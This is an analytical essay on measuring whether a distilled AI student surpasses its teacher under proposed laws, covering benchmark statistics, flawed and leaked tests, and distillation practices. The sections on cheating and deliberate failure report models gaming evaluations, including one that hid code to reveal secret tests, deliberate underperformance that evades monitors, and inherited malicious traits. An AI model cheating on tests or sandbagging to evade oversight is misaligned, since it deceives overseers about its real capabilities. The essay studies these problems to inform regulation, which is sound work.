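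Neither institute describes GLM-5.2 as distilled. A later open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is more relevant here because Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested K3 together. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and did not gain full control of the target program, the most serious result, on any of the 41 tasks, while the best US models did so on an average of 20. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached step 28.5.

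The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the accusation to the scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone who copied Claude through its public service would collect plenty of programming and general knowledge but hardly any examples of attacks. K3 would then match its teacher in ordinary work and trail it in hacking. This explanation is plausible, and if it's right, safeguards on a teacher also limit what an unauthorised student can learn from it.

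But the evidence is weak. The accusation is unproven, the institutes don't mention distillation in their assessment, and GLM-5.2 has an even lower cyber score than K3. A model that trailed the frontier for any other reason could produce the same results. Testing the idea would require comparing K3 with Fable domain by domain, with and without Fable's filters. Filters also can't stop a student's developer from teaching it to hack by other means. A computer can check whether an attack worked, so reinforcement learning can build the skill without a teacher, which could explain S's lead over T.

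Claude Opus 5 is better evidence that one kind of ability can improve without the other. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the model rivals Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in many practical tasks but is weaker in offensive cyber and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. If so, a developer can deliberately limit a dangerous skill while the rest of the model improves. A rule based on dangerous capabilities would reward this, but a test based on average ability would not, and under such a test weakness in hacking could even leave room for more improvement elsewhere.

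### What the tests can miss

K3's overall cyber rating depends on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model let the institutes run only a few tests. Scores on that benchmark can change even when the model doesn't. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. Tests also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning effort, and OpenAI suspects that it had memorized some of the flaws during training. OpenAI has retired two of its older cyber tests because models had become too good at them, and is considering retiring two of the biology tests in the table above for the same reason.

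Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to replace than a maths exam. A regulator can't publish a realistic test of attack skills without helping attackers and spoiling the test, so a developer whose student fails may never see the questions. For their capability tests, the institutes also ran closed US models with the outer filters switched off, which an ordinary rival couldn't arrange for its student's teacher. CAISI didn't remove the refusals trained into the models, so some of the scores may be too low. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their capabilities.

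A model may also deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without being detected when pushed to evade its monitors. The pressure was artificial, and OpenAI's wider tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The finding still matters here because a developer wants a low score under this law.

Cost also matters. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that each task cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. At those prices, an attacker with a fixed budget could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 45 times as often. A student that is worse at hacking than its teacher can be more useful to an attacker if it costs far less and the attacker can remove its safeguards, and neither a relative nor an absolute score would show that.

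Distillation can also pass on traits that no capability test would measure. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they call subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a preference for owls, had it write only sequences of numbers with no visible connection to owls, and trained a student on the numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and about 60% of the time afterwards. Similarly, when the teacher had learned to give malicious answers, some of its students began to give them too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations from the data.

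The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models, so it is mainly a concern for distillation inside one company, where developers often build both models from the same base. This is also where the EU's comparison is easiest to pass. A rule that compares the student with its teacher can't catch an inherited trait, because both models have it. The assessor would have to think of the trait first, then test the student's behaviour against a fixed standard.

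## Deciding whether a measured difference is real

S scored 38% on offensive cyber and T scored 30%, but a different set of tasks would have produced slightly different scores. If each model attempted 200 tasks in every domain, S solved 76 cyber tasks and T solved 60, and part of that gap may be luck.

The standard error shows how large a gap luck tends to produce. If testers draw a separate random sample of n tasks for each model, and t and s are the teacher's and student's scores as fractions, the standard error of the difference is

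√( t(1 − t)/n + s(1 − s)/n )

For cyber, the standard error is 4.7 points, so S's lead is 1.7 standard errors. If the two models were equally capable, the student would lead by more than 1.65 standard errors only 5% of the time. Researchers often accept a lead above that threshold as real, and call this a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Domain (invented scores, 200 tasks per model) | S's lead in points | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
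|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +12 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Coding | +4 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| Science questions | +2 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Factual recall | −26 | 4.8 | −5.4 |
| Instruction-following | −9 | 3.9 | −2.3 |
| Offensive cyber | +8 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Biology troubleshooting | −5 | 4.9 | −1.0 |

S's leads in maths and cyber pass the bar, but its leads in coding and science could easily be luck. The majority result is therefore uncertain, because S would lead in only three of the seven domains if either of those small leads were not real. The average test pools 1,400 tasks per model, but S's average deficit of 2 points is still only 1.2 standard errors. Under the danger-threshold test with a cyber level of 35, S is 0.9 standard errors above the level and T is 1.5 below it, so the assessor couldn't be confident about either. Only the all-domain result is secure, because a deficit in one domain is enough to fail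 that test and S's deficit in factual recall is beyond doubt.

These calculations assume that the 200 tasks represent a larger population of similar tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance that the US standards agency published in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed list of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on similar questions in general. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed list even when it is unclear whether they differ in general. A law about hacking should use generalized accuracy, since attackers won't confine themselves to the regulator's list. NIST's draft guide to automated testing, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends that evaluators report standard errors or confidence intervals, according to Executive Gov.

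### Seven chances of a false alarm

Under an any-domain test, a lucky result in one domain is enough to condemn a student. If S and T were equally capable in all seven domains, and the seven results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%

With 50 domains, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92%. The usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With seven domains, each test then has a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, and a lead has to exceed 2.45 standard errors. S's maths lead still passes, but its 8-point cyber lead doesn't. The cyber lead would pass if the law covered only cyber, so adding harmless domains to the list makes it harder to prove a dangerous lead.

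*evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, re-analysed a public leaderboard of several models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

Repeated testing causes the same problem. Suppose an illegal student has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If its developer may run the test ten times with fresh tasks and submit the best result, the student passes about 40% of the time. A law therefore has to limit retests or pool their results.

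### Who has to prove it

So far the regulator has had to prove that S is better. A law could instead require the developer to prove that S is not better by more than a margin, say 5 points. The developer would succeed only if the upper bound on S's lead, calculated as the measured lead plus 1.65 standard errors, was below 5 points.

| Domain (invented scores) | Upper bound on S's lead | Can the regulator prove that S is better? | Can the developer prove that S leads by less than 5? |
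|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +19 | yes | no |
| Coding | +12 | no | no |
| Science questions | +9 | no | no |
| Factual recall | −18 | no | yes |
| Instruction-following | −3 | no | yes |
| Offensive cyber | +16 | yes, without the correction | no |
| Biology troubleshooting | +3 | no | yes |

In coding and science, neither side can prove its case, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. The developer might point out that the coding lead is not statistically significant, but *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing researchers, warns that such a result is not evidence that two methods are equivalent. The researchers may have run too few tests to detect a difference. Here the coding result is compatible with a true lead of 12 points.

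The contrast is greater if the regulator has to prove that S leads by more than the same 5-point margin. The regulator can prove this only in maths, where the lower bound is 5.04, and in no domain with the Bonferroni correction. With the same scores and margin, S would be in breach of the law in four domains or in none, depending on who has the burden of proof.

The idea of putting the burden of proof on the developer comes from medicine, where researchers run non-inferiority trials to show that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a margin fixed in advance. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains that such a trial assumes the new drug is worse by at least the margin, and succeeds only if the results rule this out. Similarly, a law on distillation would assume that s − t ≥ m, where m is the margin, and the developer would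 have to rule that out.

The guidance gives the example of reteplase, a treatment for heart attacks. Earlier trials had found that an established drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1. The FDA decided that a new drug should preserve at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the reteplase trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

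The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes a closer parallel, which it calls non-inferior safety. The company has to show that a new treatment doesn't raise the risk of side effects by an unacceptable amount. Medical regulators usually allow a 2.5% chance of error in these trials, not 5%. At that stricter level, the upper bound for biology is +4.7, so S would still narrowly pass.

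The draft also strongly discourages choosing or changing a margin after seeing the results. It says that if no feasible trial could rule out a difference that matters, the company should admit this rather than invent a wider margin that it can meet. An AI regulator would face the same temptation to widen the margin when good tasks are scarce.

A margin is necessary even with plenty of data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough that an effect far too small to matter could be statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026) tested models on English and Korean puzzles and found a detectable difference between the languages for four models. The differences were at most 4.8 points, well inside the study's 10-point margin. If a law had no margin, a regulator with 100,000 tasks could ban a student for leading its teacher by half a point.

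A developer that has to pass every domain needs no Bonferroni correction, because a student that exceeds the margin in any domain has at most a 5% chance of passing that domain. With too few tasks, however, harmless students will often fail. If S and T were equal and scored around 50%, 200 tasks per model would give the developer only about a one in four chance of passing a single domain. An 80% chance would take about 1,240 tasks per model, and an 80% chance of passing all seven domains would take about 2,460 tasks per model in each domain.

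### How many tasks are enough

If S's true lead in cyber is 8 points, a test with 200 tasks per model would detect it only about half the time, or less than a quarter of the time with the correction. To detect a true lead d with 80% probability, the number of tasks per model has to be

n = (z + 0.84)² × [t(1 − t) + s(1 − s)] / d²

where z is the bar in standard errors, and 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80%. For the cyber lead, n is about 430 with a bar of 1.65 and about 750 with a bar of 2.45. Because the formula divides by d², the 4-point lead in coding would need about 1,730 tasks.

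Few tests of dangerous capabilities are that large. On CyScenarioBench, which has only ten tasks, Astra completed nine long attacks and Sol completed six. If the two models were equally capable and 15 of their 20 results were successes, Astra would get nine or more about 15% of the time. On FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, a difference much too large to be luck.

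Testers can use many fewer tasks if they give both models the same ones. With separate samples, S might score higher only because it got easier tasks. In a paired test, testers subtract T's result from S's on each task, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in error and recommends it wherever feasible.

The more the two models tend to fail the same tasks, the fewer tasks a paired comparison needs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing typically cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by about half. Detecting the cyber lead would then take about 215 shared tasks, or 375 with the correction. With the original 200, the lead would rise from 1.7 to 2.4 standard errors, just short of 2.45. A student trained to imitate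 its teacher probably fails many of the same tasks, so pairing could help more, but extra training in one subject would reduce the benefit.

Testers can also ask each model to answer every task several times and average the results, rather than counting only the best attempt. In Miller's example with 198 shared questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest gap that the test will usually detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the standard error on HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions, from 6 points to between 1 and 2.

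Averaging several answers to each task can't remove the luck involved in which tasks the testers chose. In the maths comparison by Fang and colleagues, the student's largest lead, 9 points, came from a contest with only 30 problems. They evidently averaged several answers to each problem, since a score of 68.96% doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30. A different set of 30 problems might still have suited the teacher better.

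All these figures assume that the tasks are independent. If 20 tasks concern the same computer network, a model that understands the network may solve most of them, so they provide less evidence than 20 unrelated tasks. When Miller allowed for such clusters, the standard error almost doubled on MGSM, which repeats 250 maths questions in ten languages, and tripled on the reading test DROP. If clustering doubled the standard error in cyber, S's lead would fall from 1.7 standard errors to less than 1. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) provides a non-inferiority test for two models evaluated on the same clustered data, which is almost exactly what a developer would need under this law.

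Even a careful calculation may leave out sources of error, such as the wording of the prompts or the choice of an AI judge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical reported standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard errors for the invented scores were too small by that much, S's maths lead would fall from 2.8 standard errors to between 1.1 and 1.7, and might not pass even the lower bar.

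A single success can sometimes be enough to show that a model has reached an absolute danger level. Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because guessing could hardly have produced the answer. The same is true of a working attack on a well-protected system. The attack proves that the model is capable of it, but doesn't show whether the teacher was too.

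### When a test makes the models look alike

Adding tasks reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a test that is wrong in the same direction every time. According to the American guidance, sloppiness is especially dangerous in a non-inferiority trial. Poor measurements tend to hide differences between drugs, which makes a good drug more likely to fail an ordinary trial and an inferior drug more likely to pass a non-inferiority trial.

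Saturated tests can hide a real difference. If T scores 97% in a domain, S can lead by at most 3 points, so its developer can easily show that the lead is below 5, even if S is far more capable on harder tasks. Tests that are much too hard can also hide a difference, because both models may score zero. Drug regulators address this problem by checking for "assay sensitivity", a trial's ability to detect a difference if there is one. An AI regulator could check this by including a third model that it knows to be much weaker or stronger than T. If the test can't separate that model from T, a pass for S is no evidence that S and T are close in capability.

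Flawed tasks also hide differences. If grading mistakes make 30% of the tasks impossible, the student's 7-point lead on the working tasks becomes 4.9 points on the whole set, too small to meet a 5-point margin.

That proportion is realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of 731 public programming tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. Software agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken. The true figure could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

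Some of the flaws cause correct work to fail. The hidden tests may require details missing from the instructions, or the instructions may suggest the wrong behaviour. Other tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the flawed ones. A student trained by writing code until it passes automatic tests may be unusually good at passing tests that check too little, so flawed tasks could also exaggerate its lead.

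OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after the audit. It had made that recommendation only in February, when it gave up on the benchmark's predecessor. Epoch AI also corrected FrontierMath, its set of very difficult maths problems, in June 2026. A regulator should expect errors in its own tests, and should decide which tasks to remove without knowing which model failed them. An auditor who looked for faults only in the tasks that T failed would raise T's score and make S look safer.

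### Leaked questions

A model may also score well because it has seen the questions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated", meaning that test material has entered models' training data. In distillation, test questions can also reach the student through the teacher. A teacher trained on them may reproduce them, perhaps with new names and numbers, when it writes exercises for the student. A filter that searches the student's training data for exact copies would miss the altered questions.

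A few leaked tasks can account for a large lead. Suppose 24 of S's 200 cyber tasks had leaked and S solved all 24. It would then have solved only 52 of the other 176, or 29.5%, slightly below T's 30%. A larger test with the same proportion of leaked tasks would give the same false lead and make it look more certain.

A developer that wants its student to score low has no reason to leak questions to it, so a leak to the student could harm an honest developer whose student is legal. Leaks to the teacher are a greater risk to the public because they raise the score the student must stay below. The best protection is to write new tasks after both models have finished training and keep them private. If only a few such tasks are available, the assessor can at least check whether the student's lead is much smaller on them than on the old ones.

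### Cheating and deliberate failure

Models sometimes obtain a high score by cheating. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways:

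| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The middle interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos on the standard figure.

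Sol's confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the results, but not for the choice of scoring rule. Suppose a teacher had a time horizon of exactly 50 hours. If cheating counts as failure, Sol's whole interval is below 50 hours and an assessor would confidently conclude that Sol had not surpassed the teacher, but if cheating counts as success, Sol would be far ahead.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense in most domains, because the model didn't do the task, but it is a poor rule for offensive cyber. A model that breaks into the grading system to steal an answer is hacking, so it has shown some of the ability that the test is supposed to measure. The assessor should record such attempts as evidence of cyber ability, even if they earn no marks in coding.

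Deliberate underperformance lowers a model's score. Suppose S can solve 38% of the cyber tasks but deliberately fails a third of those. Its measured score is about 25%, nearly 5 points below T's. With 200 tasks, the upper bound on its lead is about +3, so the developer passes the non-inferiority test. With 20,000 tasks, the bound falls to about −4, which makes the assessor more confident in the wrong conclusion that S has not surpassed T.

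An assessor could look for odd patterns, such as failing easy tasks but solving hard ones of the same kind. A model that understood the test could avoid such patterns by deliberately failing only the hardest tasks it could solve. This is plausible, because METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. Light retraining might reveal the hidden ability, as it has with models that show an ability only when given a password. The model's private reasoning might also reveal that it intended to fail, and OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's reasoning.

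METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since the company's monitoring had caught it. If later models are caught misbehaving much less, METR might become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary testing before release can't rule this out, and outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to do so. A law that puts the burden of proof on the developer could require that access for a student to pass, and treat the student's low misbehavior score as unproven if the developer doesn't grant it.

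## Which distillation practices each test would allow

Before training a student, a developer would want to know whether the law is likely to permit it, which depends on the purpose of the distillation as well as on the test. Some practices aim for a student slightly weaker than its teacher, while others are useful only if the student surpasses it.

### Seven practices in use

The oldest use of distillation is compression, in which a large general model trains a smaller one to do the same work. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview of laboratories' reports, gives Qwen3 as an example. A large Qwen3 model supplied its probabilities for text that small students wrote, which took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning.

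A specialist model only has to be good at one job. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI trained 32-billion-parameter models to resolve reported problems in one software project each. For each project, they used 8,000 worked examples from GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter teacher, at a cost of about $1,300.

Many developers start with distillation and continue with reinforcement learning. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter student this way. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model with 671 billion parameters, generated the answers to all of the student's programming questions. The student was then trained with reinforcement learning on one subject at a time.

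In 2026, most leading laboratories also began training one student from several teachers. Reinforcement learning in one subject tends to damage skills in another, so they train a separate copy of a model for each subject and then use all the copies to teach a single student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction-following. *MOPD-Router* (2026) names GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as other models made this way, and according to Hugging Face, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten teachers.

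A teacher can also be weaker than its student. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) improved an 8-billion-parameter model using two smaller models that were both worse than it at maths and programming.

In self-distillation, the teacher is either the student with extra help or an earlier version of the student. For Composer 2.5, a coding model, Cursor put a hint about the desired behaviour into the prompt and trained the model to behave the same way without the hint. The developers of GLM-5 used an earlier checkpoint as a teacher to restore skills that later training had damaged.

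Finally, laboratories use existing models to write training data for the next large model. Lu and Liu (2026) note in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* that the best teacher available for a frontier model often comes from the previous generation, and that recent commercial models mostly learn from text their teachers wrote, citing Qwen and DeepSeek models from 2025. Of the seven practices, this one is closest to the loop the proposed bans are meant to prevent.

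### The verdicts

In the table below, "allowed" means that a student made this way usually stays below its teacher, and "barred" means that it usually surpasses its teacher if the training works. The any-domain test has a margin of 2 points. A merged student has to stay below the best teacher in each domain. If a model teaches itself using hints, the same model without the hints counts as the teacher. The last column assumes a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations for the student and teacher combined, and a strong teacher that took as much compute as the invented teacher T.

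| Practice | All-domain | Any-domain | Majority | Average | Danger-threshold | Inherited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller general model | Allowed | Depends | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Narrow specialist | Allowed | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Depends | Barred |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | Allowed | Barred | Depends | Depends | Depends | Barred |
| Several teachers merged | Allowed | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Barred |
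| Weak teacher, stronger student | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred | Depends | Depends |
| Self-distillation | Depends | Barred | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Synthetic data for the next large model | Depends | Barred | Barred | Barred | Depends | Barred |

Compression usually passes the ability tests because the student usually trails its teacher in every domain, as the 8-billion-parameter student of Liu and colleagues did. It could still fail the any-domain test, since carefully chosen training material or luck can produce a 2-point lead in one of many domains. The invented student S is smaller than T, but it belongs with the students that went through reinforcement learning, because plain imitation is unlikely to give it a 12-point lead in maths. The compute ceiling bars compression whatever the ability tests show, because T's training alone exceeds it.

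The any-domain test bars most specialists because beating general models at one job is the reason for building one. If that job is on the list and the training works, the student is illegal. The results from Shen and colleagues show how much then depends on the margin:

| Software project | Tasks | Teacher (%) | Specialist student (%) | Student's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 51.2 | 52.2 | +1.0 |
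| SymPy | 75 | 48.9 | 51.1 | +2.2 |
| Sphinx | 44 | 43.5 | 37.1 | −6.4 |

A 2-point margin bars the SymPy specialist and allows the other two. But the SymPy specialist's lead is fewer than two tasks out of 75, so an assessor couldn't show that it was real. A regulator who listed coding as a single domain would probably allow all three. When Shen and colleagues trained a student on many projects with the same teacher, it solved 46.6% of the full set of 500 tasks, compared with the teacher's 50.5%. The other ability tests allow specialists because these models are mediocre outside their specialty, though the danger-threshold test may bar one that specialises in hacking.

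Reinforcement learning can take a student past its teacher without the teacher's involvement. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, the Nemotron-Cascade student scored 63.1% after distillation and 74.6% after reinforcement learning, compared with the teacher's 73.3%. If the law tested the student straight after distillation, a developer could pass the test and then continue training, so the test has to apply to the finished model.

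The finished student leads on five of fourteen benchmarks, by up to 5 points, but trails by an average of 2.6 points across all fourteen, so only the any-domain test would bar it. Four of the five leads come from LiveCodeBench, and two of those cover mostly the same months of problems, so the majority count depends on how a regulator groups them. Other students do better, including the one that Fang and colleagues trained in mathematics, which had a higher average than its teacher. Whether the majority and average tests would allow this practice therefore depends on each student's results. The all-domain test would usually allow it because reinforcement learning improves some subjects much more than others. The Nemotron-Cascade student, for example, is still 11 points behind its teacher in graduate-level science.

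Merged students tend to finish very close to their best teachers. In *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the student was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model. It beat the specialist teacher on five of seven benchmarks, by at most 1.8 points, and trailed on the other two, by 0.8 and 2.2. Its average lead was less than 0.1 points, which is too small to be meaningful, but it still surpassed its teachers under the majority and average tests. The any-domain test allows it because every lead is within the margin. If no specialist reaches a danger level, a merged student usually won't either, but it could if an attack requires a combination of skills that no single specialist had.

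Self-distillation is hard to classify because its results vary. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, measured how closely a teacher's corrections matched the direction of the changes that would make a correct answer more likely. When the teacher was the same model as the student but had a worked solution in its prompt, summarising the solution nearly doubled this agreement for a 1.7-billion-parameter model but slightly reduced it for a 0.6-billion-parameter one. A regulator therefore couldn't judge the result from the method. A noticeable gain in any listed domain is enough to fail the any-domain test. A model that recovers its old skills and keeps its new ones, the aim of GLM-5's developers, could fail the all-domain test too.

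A successor trained on an older model's data will normally be better at most things, so the majority and average tests bar it. The all-domain test permits it if one neglected skill has slipped. This can happen without any plan to evade the law, because improving one skill can make others worse, which the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls the "see-saw" effect. Measurement error can also make a successor that is better in every domain appear worse in one. Suppose a successor is truly 5 points better in all seven domains, and each model attempts a separate set of 200 tasks per domain. If scores are near 50%, the successor will appear to trail in at least one domain about two times in three, and the law will permit it.

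### When the student was ahead from the start

If the teacher is weak, a student can fail any test that compares their abilities before distillation begins. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with two smaller models as teachers, the 8-billion-parameter student already beat both on all seven maths and coding benchmarks. It would have failed even the all-domain test if distillation had not improved it at all.

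But weak teachers can meaningfully improve a student. Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens of text, then used each to help train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The student learned from both the actual next word and the teacher's probabilities. They compared it with an otherwise identical model trained on the same text in the same order without a teacher.

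A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, had an average accuracy of 37.8% on 15 benchmarks, below the twin's 40.1%. Its student still did 1.3% better than the twin, or about half a point. A teacher of the same size as the student, trained on the same amount of text, produced a gain of 1.5%. The weakest teachers harmed their students. Lu and Liu tried six ways of balancing the two sources and reported the best for each kind of measurement, so part of such a small gain may come from that selection.

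Yu and colleagues found larger effects by using the difference between two weak models. They add it to a frozen copy of the student, and the combination serves as the teacher:

teacher's probabilities = softmax(z_student + α × (z₊ − z₋))

Each z is a model's list of raw scores for the possible next tokens, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The better weak model supplies z₊ and the worse one z₋, while α sets how strongly the difference between them shifts the student's scores. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the right one gets a probability of 50% from the better weak model, 20% from the worse weak model and 40% from the student. The better model's odds on the right token are four times the worse model's. With α at 1, the student's odds therefore rise fourfold, from 2:3 to 8:3, and its probability rises to 73%, higher than any of the three models originally gave.

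Their students' average maths scores were:

| Source of the difference | Better weak model | Student before | Student after | Lead over weak model | Gain over earlier self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4B model after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 17.0 | 51.8 | +3.0 | +34.8 |
| A 4B model and a 0.6B model | 14.9 | 17.0 | 23.0 | +8.1 | +6.0 |
| A 4B model with right and wrong hints | 14.9 | 17.0 | 18.4 | +3.5 | +1.4 |

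In the first row, the "weak" teacher was smaller than the student but far better at maths. Ordinary distillation left the student at 46.5, just below the teacher, and the new method raised it above the teacher. Although the student had trained only on maths, its score on graduate-level science questions also rose, from 38.9 to 56.5, compared with the teacher's 51.8.

*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) mentions two similar methods, and a third that passes gains on to a successor model using fewer training updates than reinforcement learning. A ban on self-improvement that assumed only a stronger model can teach would be badly incomplete.

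In the second row, the student's lead over the better weak model grew from 2.1 to 8.1 points, and the distillation was responsible only for the growth. The law therefore has to compare the student with its own earlier self as well. Using the earlier self alone would go too far, because every useful distillation improves the student, including harmless compression. A better baseline is the higher of the two scores in each domain:

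lead = student after − max(teacher, student before)

This counts only ability that neither model already had. The leads in the three rows become 3.0, 6.0 and 1.4. With a 2-point margin, the student in the last row is therefore allowed, even though it leads the weak model by 3.5.

A legislator would still have to choose one of the ability tests for this comparison. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) trained three copies of the same 9-billion-parameter model, each with a different specialist teacher, and tested them on six benchmarks. Compared with its earlier version, the copy with the maths teacher gained up to 6.9 points in maths and lost up to 2 in coding, and its average rose by 1 point. The copy with the coding teacher improved on all six benchmarks. The copy with the instruction-following teacher got worse on four and better on two, and its average rose by 0.2 points. All three surpassed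 their earlier versions on average, but only the copy with the coding teacher passed the all-domain or majority test.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) is a good example of how to do the measurement, although it studies reinforcement learning without a teacher. It compares each trained version with the original on the same tasks, with the same software and settings, and gives a paired 95% interval for every gain. One version's score on a software benchmark rose from 86.9% to 92.1%.

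The developer could try to make the earlier self look strong. In *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) merge the specialists' parameters to give the student a good start before distilling. Comparing the final student with the version just before distillation would leave out whatever the merging had added, so the law should use the version that existed when the project began.

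When a model learns from a teacher from the start of its training, as in Lu and Liu's study, it has no capable earlier version to compare it with. The fair comparison is with an otherwise identical model trained without the teacher. Training a second model is affordable at 1.7 billion parameters, but few companies would train a frontier model twice to satisfy a regulator.

### Gains that add up over generations

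A margin lets small gains accumulate. Suppose the law allows a student to lead its teacher by up to 2 points, and each student gains 1.9 points and then becomes the next teacher:

| Generation | Lead over own teacher | Lead over first ancestor | If the baseline moves | If the baseline is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | Allowed | Barred |
| 5 | 1.9 | 9.5 | Allowed | Barred |
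| 10 | 1.9 | 19.0 | Allowed | Barred |

A moving baseline allows the tenth student even though it is 19 points ahead of the model that began the chain. A baseline fixed to that first model already rules out the second student, as well as any later one more than 2 points better than the first model. A fixed baseline also gives each company a different limit, so a laboratory whose chain began with a strong model could release students that a rival with a weaker first model could not.

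As with effective compute, a legislator could cap both the individual steps and the total. With limits of 2 points per generation and 6 overall, the third student would be legal at 5.7 points, but the fourth would not.

The permitted pace also depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose each model attempts a separate set of 10,000 tasks and scores near 50%, so the allowance for error is about 1.2 points. If the developer must prove that the student's lead is below 2 points, the measured lead must be below 0.8 points, and ten generations can gain about 8 points. If the regulator must prove that the lead is above 2 points, each student's measured lead can be up to 3.2 points, and ten generations can gain about 32 points.

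A chain of models can also improve when no student beats its teachers. Ma and colleagues merged specialists into a student, used reinforcement learning to turn that student into new specialists, and merged those into a second student. On their scale, the original model scores 0 and the first specialists score 1. The first student reached 0.937, the new specialists 1.030, and the second student 0.986. Each student scored below its own teachers, but the second was better than the first. The average test would have permitted both students even with a margin of zero, because the growth came from reinforcement learning between the two distillations.

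With a fixed baseline, the legislator would have detected this only by choosing the original model as the ancestor, because even the second student was still slightly below the first specialists. The choice of ancestor therefore matters as much as the decision to fix one.

### Whether a relative test asks the right question

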